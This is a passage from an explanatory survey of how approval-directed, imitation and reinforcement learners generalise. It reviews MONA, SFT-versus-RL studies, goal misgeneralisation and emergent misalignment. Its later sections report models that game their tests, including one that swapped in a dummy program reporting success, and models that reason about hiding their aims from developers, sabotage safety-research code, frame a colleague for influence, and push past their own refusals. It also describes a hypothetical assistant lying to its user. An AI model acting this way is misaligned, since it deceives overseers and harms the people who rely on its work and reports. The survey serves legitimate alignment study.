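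Farquhar and colleagues found a clearer failure when the approval depended on results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of a decision-making model and used the outcome of its decision as the approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable answer, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

This finding conflicts with part of Christiano's description. He listed hindsight among the things that could improve Hugh's ratings, whereas MONA depends on withholding it. Silver and Sutton's objection to ratings that people give before seeing results is an argument for allowing hindsight. An overseer who sees results can reward a surprising success, but may also reward a trick that only looks like a success.

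Farquhar and colleagues describe several compromises. The safest overseer approves only of actions that would help with a plan the overseer could complete. A less restrictive one approves of any action that looks useful, assuming the machine will carry on sensibly. An overseer could also commission a research team or open a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders might notice the hints about nationality in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high score, without anyone telling the overseer why.

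### As much foresight as the overseer can use

Approval can give a machine planning ability that plain copying lacks. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an idealised case. Let $Q_E(s,a)$ be the total reward that follows if the machine takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the expert then takes over. If the immediate reward plus the approval equals $Q_E$, MONA picks the action with the highest $Q_E$, and the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert's in every situation. Suppose that when a pallet blocks the aisle, the driver always waits for a colleague, which is worth 5 points, although going round would be worth 7. A perfect imitator would also wait, but the MONA robot goes round because approval lets it improve on her habit one step at a time.

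The proof assumes that the overseer's estimates are right. An example in the same paper shows that partial foresight can be worse than none. One path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, a total of 91, and the other brings −1, 10 and −100, a total of −91. Someone who looks only at the first step chooses the first path, but someone who looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and chooses the second. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to show that a longer planning horizon doesn't always help a machine. The example applies equally to an overseer who can see how a chemical behaves for an hour but not for a day.

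Move 37, in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, is the best-known example of what approval would miss. Top players first took it for a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. They don't recommend accepting this limitation yet, because today's systems can do only limited harm. They developed the method for much more capable systems whose plans people can't check.

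Christiano's version might reach further, because Hugh can also rate the steps of a search. He might not see the point of Move 37 but still approve of simulating one more line of play, and then of playing whichever move won most of the simulated games. Christiano regarded it as an advantage that many small approved steps can add up to a decision too subtle for Hugh to understand. The warehouse planner could similarly approve of a program that simulates thousands of floor plans, and then judge the winner by adding up the walking distances. The search would provide the foresight, and she would need only enough foresight of her own to recognise a sound search method. This also brings back some of the risk MONA was designed to remove, because she would be trusting a result without knowing why it works. If the simulator has a flaw, a thorough search may find a plan that exploits it.

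In a new domain, the robot also has to predict the ratings. Christiano counted it as an advantage that people needn't decide in advance how an approval-directed agent should handle an unforeseen situation, because the agent will do whatever they would most approve of. But a frozen network that was never trained on ratings for chemical spills must extrapolate from ratings for dropped boxes, just as an imitator extrapolates from the driver's actions and a reinforcement learner from its rewards. If the driver is available and a chemist can advise her, her ratings can supply foresight that the robot lacks. If she knows no more about the chemical than the robot does, approval lets the robot use its own abilities instead of copying hers, but her ratings don't help it predict which way the fluid will run.

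## What comparisons of fine-tuned language models show

Language models allow a fairly direct test of how far a frozen network can extrapolate from demonstrations or from rewards. Researchers train one copy of a model on example answers and another on scores for its own answers, then test both on a task that neither has practised. The copies share a design and the same earlier training on human text, so differences in their results should come from the last stage of training. In the best-known experiment, the copy trained by reinforcement learning did much better on the new task. Later experiments showed that much of this gap depended on which examples were used to train the other copy.

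### One rule in training, another in the test

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, first applied some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, in which a program checked each answer. They used the same amount of computation for both.

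In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards, using each once, to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new values. The second task was to follow written directions through city streets. In training the model answered with compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the pictures, using red suits instead of black, or cities around the world instead of New York.

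| Test | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
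| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. The navigation figures for new direction words count single steps rather than whole routes. If errors were independent, a rise from 80.8% to 91.8% per step would raise the chance of completing a ten-step route from 12% to 43%. In the card game, reinforcement learning added only 3 to 3.5 percentage points under the new values, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. So when the rules changed, the gap between the two methods came mostly from the large drop in SFT's scores. Reinforcement learning's largest improvement came when the rules stayed the same and only the scenery changed.

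The models also got help during the test. After each answer, the checking program returned a message that the model could read before trying again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, reinforcement learning raised the card-game score under new values by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points when they allowed up to ten. So although the weights were frozen, these tests don't fit neatly into the no-feedback column of the earlier table of four cases.

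The reinforcement learner also needed imitation first. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rules when it started from a copy overtrained with SFT.

### An imitator that ignored its instructions

A model that chose at random among the four new direction words would probably score well above 1.3%, so the imitator may have worked out the correct direction but kept answering with the old words. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

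One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The training puzzles had one box on a 6 by 6 grid, and a search program supplied 3,981 example moves, each labelled "up", "down", "left" or "right". After SFT on these moves, Qwen solved 98% of ordinary puzzles. When the prompt renamed the moves, for instance as 1, 2, 3 and 4, it solved none.

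Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt still gave the new names but the grading program accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it had kept its skill at Sokoban but was ignoring the instructions. Since the names never changed in training, a model could fit the examples perfectly without using the instructions, much as the corridor robot could fit its log without looking for the parcel.

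The remedy was to give every training example its own random words for the four moves. Qwen then solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names, and none in the fake version. The training formula had not changed, so the examples caused the collapse, rather than imitation itself. But the remedy also makes the test easier, because unfamiliar names are no longer a new kind of situation for a model trained on thousands of them. The remedy works only if designers know in advance what will change.

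Larger puzzles are a better test of a new domain. Varying the names didn't help with those, but a chain of thought (reasoning that the model writes out before it answers) did. The table gives Qwen's results.

| Sokoban test | SFT on moves alone | SFT with varied names and written reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Renamed moves (three versions) | 0% | 97–100% | 55–76% |
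| One box on a 10 by 10 grid | 64% | 74% | 34% |
| Two boxes on a 6 by 6 grid | 35% | 58% | 36% |
| Two boxes on a 10 by 10 grid | 19% | 40% | 10% |

In the card game, the improved SFT also matched or beat reinforcement learning on most tests. The main exception was a five-card version, where Llama succeeded 37% of the time after reinforcement learning and 23% after SFT.

This doesn't establish that imitation is better, because the reinforcement learner's training in Sokoban put it at a disadvantage. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the same move as the search program and a small credit for a wrong move in the right format, so it was rewarded for imitation rather than for finding its own solutions. The Llama reinforcement learner solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles. Lin and colleagues also list no reinforcement learner trained with varied names. With fixed names, Qwen scored 73%, 80%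 and 22% on the three renamed versions after imitating written reasoning, and 76%, 69% and 55% after reinforcement learning.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Renaming a move is a small change, so other researchers have tested how models trained on mathematics do in other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open models that did well on mathematics. Models that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning tended to improve in other subjects too, while SFT often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

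Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak result for SFT and then found that it depended on when training stopped. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, to imitate 20,480 correct solutions to mathematics problems, all with long chains of thought written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the examples, the smaller model's programming score had risen from 37.5% to 42.2%, but its instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3%. They then continued training to eight passes.

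| Test | Before SFT | Lowest point | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 37.5% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 41.8% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | 61.8% | 37.8% | 74.4% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 36.1% | 68.9% |

All four low points came about a quarter of the way through the first pass. By then the model had started to imitate the length of the solutions without their substance. Its average answer to a science question grew from about 1,000 tokens to about 23,000, then shrank to 9,000 as the scores recovered. The same pattern appeared with three random seeds.

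The scores also depended on what the model imitated. Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions with human-written ones to the same problems. These solutions were mostly short and of uneven quality, and the programming score fell to 20.4%. Even the score on a standard mathematics test fell, from 77.8% to 74.8%. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game instead raised the mathematics score to 91.5% and the programming score to 43.8%. The game teaches almost no mathematics, so the model seems to have picked up habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

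These habits also carried over to harmful requests. The share that the model fully complied with rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after it imitated long solutions, but only to 23.3% after it imitated the same solutions with the exploratory reasoning removed. The model often wrote a justification for answering, such as that the information was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to persist past obstacles and treated its own refusals as obstacles.

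Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT scored 3.5 to 46 points higher on all five reasoning tests. However, the SFT model was copying a model more than twice its size, while the reinforcement learning model had to find solutions on its own. The two methods also used different amounts of computation. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general.

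### Matching the number of attempts

In most of these comparisons, the reinforcement learner also had more training data. It typically makes several attempts at each question, while the imitator gets one answer to copy. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two when both learned from the same number of rollouts.

The two methods are closer than their names suggest. If $y$ is an answer and the reward $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

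$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the cloning update, averaged over the model's own attempts with the wrong ones left out. In its simplest form, then, reinforcement learning trains the model to imitate its own successes and collects new ones as the model changes. The algorithm that Hou and colleagues used also compares each attempt with others at the same question. If two of eight attempts are correct, it gives each correct one a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training also pushes the model away from its wrong attempts.

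One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas, such as science, planning and questions in Chinese. Some versions learned by imitating a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. Others imitated the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained with reinforcement learning.

| How Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics | Rollouts | Average on the 12 other tasks |
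|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on one correct answer per question, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on one correct answer per question, from the reinforcement-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on one correct answer per question, 30% from Qwen3-14B and 70% from the reinforcement-trained model | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
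| SFT on a matched number of rollouts, from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on a matched number of rollouts, from the reinforcement-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a matched number of rollouts, 10% from Qwen3-14B and 90% from the reinforcement-trained model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Imitators trained on one answer per question did about as well as the reinforcement learner at mathematics but worse elsewhere. When they were trained on a matched number of rollouts from the reinforcement-trained model, the difference almost disappeared. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning, which is about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues ran each kind of training only once. This is good evidence that the methods tied but weak evidence that imitation won. They also tied in a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, where reinforcement learning scored 42.5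 and the best mixture scored 42.6.

About 98,600 of the matched rollouts ended in a wrong answer. The imitator copied those too, and adding them improved the results. Hou and colleagues had two larger models examine 10,000 of the wrong rollouts from each dataset. One judged the steps at least mostly correct in 91% of them, and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones made no real difference (43.4 instead of 43.7).

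The averages hide a problem with the tests. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten possible answers, the model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B. Guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that the model was answering in a form the grading program couldn't read. When Ren and colleagues tested the same untrained model with a different prompt and grading set-up, it scored 34.8% rather than 9.2%.

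MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for nearly three quarters of the gap between reinforcement learning and each of the two imitators that copied single answers from one source. On the other ten tasks, reinforcement learning averages 44.7, the two imitators 43.2 and 41.7, and the untrained model 37.5. Much of the imitators' apparent failure to generalise may have been a failure to present answers properly, which resembles what Lin and colleagues found in Sokoban.

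The imitators may also have had too little training. Hou and colleagues used a single pass and a low learning rate (the size of each update), a combination that Ren and colleagues found makes SFT look especially poor outside mathematics. To check whether extra computation explained their result, Hou and colleagues repeated smaller sets of rollouts until the computation matched that of larger sets, and the larger sets still did better. Ren and colleagues found that eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000, scoring 59.9% rather than 46.8% on graduate-level science, and that eight passes through all 20,000 did better still. The two studies' results are hard to compare, partly because long chains of thought seem to need more repetition.

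### Rare ways of solving a problem

Hou and colleagues attribute the value of extra rollouts to the wider range of methods they cover. A language model sorted the rollouts into 138 categories of method, such as "parity arguments" and "unit conversion". A few methods were very common and many were rare. Counting only methods that appeared at least 100 times, one rollout per question from the reinforcement-trained model covered 101 methods and eight per question covered 132, close to the 137 that appeared during reinforcement learning.

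A method rarely used in mathematics problems may be the right one for a question in another subject. To test this, Hou and colleagues trained a model only on rollouts that used the more common methods. On MMLU-Pro, it used rare methods 455 times, compared with 550 times for a model trained on the full range of methods. The number of correct answers that used rare methods fell by a much larger proportion, from 108 to 40.

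These counts are small compared with MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions. If Hou and colleagues ran the whole test, 108 correct answers amount to less than one percentage point, even if every one depended on a rare method. The counts alone therefore account for little of a gap of five points or more in the average, though practice with many methods might make a model more flexible in ways the counts don't capture.

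They also offer a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning might need less help with rare methods. Suppose a question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by a different method. Let $F_k$ be the model's probability for answer $k$ and $p_k$ that answer's share of the examples. The two kinds of training then maximise

$$\text{SFT: }\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log F_k\qquad\qquad\text{reinforcement learning: }\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}F_k$$

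SFT weights each method by its share of the examples, so it learns rare methods weakly. Reinforcement learning gives the same reward for any correct method. For a very simple network, Hou and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning ends up using all $K$ methods about equally and can handle new questions that only one of them solves. SFT can also handle such questions if the method they require has a share of at least $1/\log K$. If that share is $1/K$ or less, the SFT model's chance of a correct answer is at most one half. With $K=100$, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%, although the theorem strictly concerns very large $K$.

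The proof's assumptions favour reinforcement learning. The simple network starts equally likely to use each correct method, and its training uses the exact average reward instead of a sample of attempts. A real model can only earn reward for methods it tries. If it uses a method once in 10,000 attempts on average, eight attempts at a question have less than a 0.1% chance of including it. An expert who demonstrates that method could teach it much sooner.

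The account also differs from that of Swamy and colleagues, who attributed the advantage of online training to good answers being easier to recognise than to produce. If rare methods are what matter, an imitator needs more varied examples rather than a standard of success.

### Why a model's own attempts may protect older abilities

A more capable expert was sometimes worse to imitate. Qwen3-14B is more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, but imitating its solutions helped Qwen2.5-7B less outside mathematics than imitating those of the reinforcement-trained Qwen2.5-7B. This may be because Qwen2.5-7B had to change more to imitate Qwen3-14B.

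Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models forget more of their earlier abilities when they learn a new task by SFT than by reinforcement learning. Models whose behaviour shifted more also forgot more. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the model tends to stay closer to its original behaviour.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model answers a question by correct method A 30% of the time and by correct method B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old, the measure used earlier for the block-stacking robot, is

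$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.30}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.10}=\ln 2.5\approx 0.92$$

Of the policies that are always right, the closest to the original model is the one that keeps the correct methods in their original proportions. An imitator whose expert always uses B ends up $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ away from the model. If the expert always uses a method that the model would have tried once in 1,000 attempts, the distance is $\ln 1{,}000\approx 6.9$. All three policies answer this question perfectly, but the same weights also store what the model knows about other subjects, and larger changes are more likely to disturb that knowledge. In practice, reinforcement learning may not preserve the proportions, so it won't always find the closest policy.

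The explanation depends on whose answers the model learns from, so an imitator can benefit too. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the imitators did best when most of their examples came from a closely related model.

Staying close to the model it started from isn't enough for a fine-tuned model to handle something new, though. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model. This helped with renamed moves, but less than varied names did, and it sometimes made the model slightly worse at ordinary and harder puzzles. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is a different question from whether it gains new ones. If a robot learns to handle chemicals without forgetting how to carry boxes, we still don't know how it would deal with its first leaking drum.

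### Copying an expert that learned by trial and error

In all three studies that challenge Chu and colleagues, the imitators learned from experts trained with reinforcement learning. In the study by Hou and colleagues, 90% of the best dataset came from a model that had just finished reinforcement learning on the same problems. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task. Ren and colleagues' imitator copied a model that had also been through reinforcement learning, and they got similar results with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, another model that learned to reason that way.

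The same could happen in a warehouse. Suppose a company trains one robot on 10,000 simulated spills, scoring it on each, until it handles them well. The company then records that robot and trains 200 others to copy its behaviour. These 200 are pure imitators, since they never receive a reward. If they can handle a spill that wasn't in the simulator, it is partly because the first robot learned what works by trial and error.

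This supports Christiano's claim that the two kinds of learner extrapolate about equally well when the expert is competent. Hou and colleagues came close to testing this directly, because they started the expert and its imitator from the same network and tested both on subjects that neither had practised. The two reached almost the same average, so learning from example answers rather than rewards did not in itself stop the imitator from generalising.

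The warehouse critic can reply that the studies don't show where a competent expert comes from, since somebody still had to run reinforcement learning to produce the one being imitated. When Ren and colleagues used human solutions instead, the model got worse. But those solutions were short and left out most of the thinking behind them, which Christiano wanted to record when he proposed collecting an explanation with each step. None of the three studies tested imitation of people who had written out their reasoning in full.

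Copying an expert trained by reinforcement learning also weakens the case for imitation as a safe method, because the copy should behave as the expert would and use any tricks the expert learned for earning reward.

Nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check. This suits reinforcement learning, but it also helped the models trained by imitation, because researchers used the same kind of check to remove wrong solutions from most of those models' datasets. With a leaking drum, both the robot's practice and the driver's demonstrations would be harder to check.

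Most of the shifts were also modest. Card values, compass directions and examination questions are all common in the human text that the models had learned to predict before fine-tuning, so these domains were new only to the last stage of training. The earlier stage was imitation for both learners, and it seems to matter a great deal. After SFT with the same training formula on the same 20,480 solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 41.8% to 63.3% on graduate-level science, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. The difference therefore came from the models as they were before fine-tuning.

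## How each kind of learner goes wrong in a new domain

Suppose two robots each handle 80 out of 100 unfamiliar spills properly. In the other 20, one robot stops and calls its driver. The other skilfully carries the leaking drum to the loading dock, because drums always went there in training. The second robot's failures do much more damage. So even if Christiano is right that imitators and reinforcement learners succeed about equally often in new domains, one kind's failures might still be more dangerous.

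### Near misses that end with a question

Christiano expected act-based agents to tolerate errors. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he argues that an agent needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed, wouldn't do such a thing and wouldn't want it as a means to anything else. He describes a "massive crater" of good-enough interpretations of someone's preferences around the right one. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate the answer, so it will eventually reach the right interpretation.

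Suppose an approval-directed robot predicts ratings between 0 and 1, and correctly expects 0.8 for stopping to ask. Driving into a person deserves 0, so the robot would have to overrate it by more than 0.8 to prefer it to asking. A network that has learned anything about people is unlikely to do that. But the robot could also hose the leaking fluid into a floor drain. Its driver has approved of hosing away spilt water hundreds of times, so the robot could easily predict 0.9 and go ahead without asking. A chemist would rate this 0.1, because the drain leads to a river, so the robot would have overrated it by 0.8.

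The argument therefore works better for familiar wrongs than for subtle ones in unfamiliar settings. Almost every record of human behaviour counts against killing the user, but hosing down a floor looks ordinary. Christiano thought a mistake in an agent's underlying framework was a more likely cause of disaster than a badly wrong model of what people want, and the crater does not protect against such a mistake.

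*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of a subtler failure. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, which always take place in restaurants. When the pandemic starts, Alice asks for a video call. An assistant that has learned "book a restaurant" instead of "book what Alice prefers" tries to change her mind by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. An agent that followed Alice's approval wouldn't tell this lie. But her approval and restaurant bookings always went together in training, so training didn't determine which of them the assistant would follow.

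### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, where a trained system stays competent in a new domain but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement on 100,000 generated levels, for 200 million steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

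When the coin was moved to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. A second test used a permeable end wall to check whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. In all 114 cases, it went through the wall and kept going. Yet the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, so two parts of the same learner had picked up different wrong goals.

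A count of collected coins can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the path of an agent that simply heads right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points probably came from avoiding monsters and other hazards.

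More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. If the fraction is much smaller, the usual objective gives little reason to learn the difference. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in one level in 1,000, and an agent that always goes right misses it there. The agent still earns 99.9% of the available reward, so training may never correct it. An alternative objective looks at the worst level instead of the average:

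$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\ell}\ \big[V^*(\ell)-V^\pi(\ell)\big]$$

Here $V^*(\ell)$ is the most reward any policy could earn in level $\ell$, and $V^\pi(\ell)$ is the reward policy $\pi$ earns. In the rare level, the agent loses all 10 points, and the objective counts that loss in full. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average reward can produce goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising this worst-case loss can't. In its experiments, existing training methods based on minimising worst-case loss were more robust, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. The designers still need a simulator that can produce the revealing levels.

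Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose between two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward, formed the hypotheses, and showed the person one picture for each. The person chose the right one. After some practice guided by that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued both hypotheses without human input got it in 65.42%.

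The wrong goals that reinforcement learners acquire are often consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a score for each agent, using a version of the Boltzmann formula for fallible experts. In 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Training had never rewarded a choice between such objects, so the agents had extended their goals in an orderly way. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different goal.

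### The same failure in an imitator

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues apply the term to any learner that could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but acts in line with a different goal. They prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten example dialogues. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out a sum. When the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher often produced a needless question such as "What's 6?" before the answer, because it had learned the rule of asking at least one question first. The cloned driver that braked whenever the dashboard light was on had learned a wrong rule in much the same way.

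In another of their examples, a reinforcement learner had in effect become an imitator. The agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost points for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could observe the points it was losing, but a score in the new domain doesn't help a frozen network that hasn't learned to respond to it.

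In all these cases, the learner applied the wrong lesson only to the kind of task it was trained on. Language models can apply a lesson to very different kinds of task.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

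Two controls helped to identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The insecure code was the same with or without the request, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it. Like the corridor recordings, the original examples fitted more than one explanation, and one that fitted very well was that a malicious author was giving people insecure code they didn't want.

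This is a problem for the error-tolerance argument. GPT-4o could predict that people would object to enslavement, and training on a few thousand examples of bad code presumably didn't remove that ability. The examples changed what kind of person the model imitated. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe also depends on which people an imitator predicts.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice.

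Wang and colleagues also produced general misalignment with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. The model became misaligned in many of these runs, although a reward contains much less information than an example answer. The researchers conclude that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

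Under reinforcement, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, but safety training made no meaningful difference when GPT-4o was fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts. This is plausible because reinforcement can only strengthen what the model tries, but the two methods were tested on different models, which may also explain the difference.

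### Cheating that spreads

Developers normally want good answers, so a grader that rewards bad ones is artificial. A more realistic case is a model that finds a loophole in a well-intentioned reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through additional training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where those cheats earned full reward.

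As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests unrelated to programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, and it reasoned about hiding its real aims from its developers. In one test, Anthropic asked it to work on code for safety research, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles Betley and colleagues' second control. They added a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to much misalignment elsewhere. So whether a learner copies bad code or earns reward for cheating, the effect on its other behaviour depends partly on what the bad behaviour seems to imply about whoever does it.

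Attempts to reproduce the result in open models have had mixed success:

| Study | Models | Did the models learn to cheat? | Did misalignment spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | In most runs | Inconsistently |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | In most runs | Yes, and inoculation prompting prevented it |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Yes | Almost not at all |

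*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) averaged six tests of misalignment. Among the models that had learned about the cheats from documents, the average reached 12.8% in the worst run. In one test, a model could frame a colleague for misconduct to increase its own influence. The smaller Olmo model did so 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. The control runs, with the cheats disabled, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so it is less clear how much of this model's score came from cheating.

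Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer link between learning to cheat and misalignment. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to cheat. They also tried to prevent the misalignment by first giving the model about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been given the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from practising it.

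In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let their models discover cheats for themselves in a wider range of tasks. One model replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, mostly in programming, but the models showed almost no misalignment elsewhere, even when the training prompt described cheating as a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a bad character, though they can't rule out that their training was too weak.

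### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Most explanations start with what the model already contained before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified such a pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning uses something the model learned from human text.

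*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* helps explain why training doesn't find the narrower lesson. It shows that a model can learn to give bad answers only in the intended area, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed in advance did not predict that the misalignment would spread.

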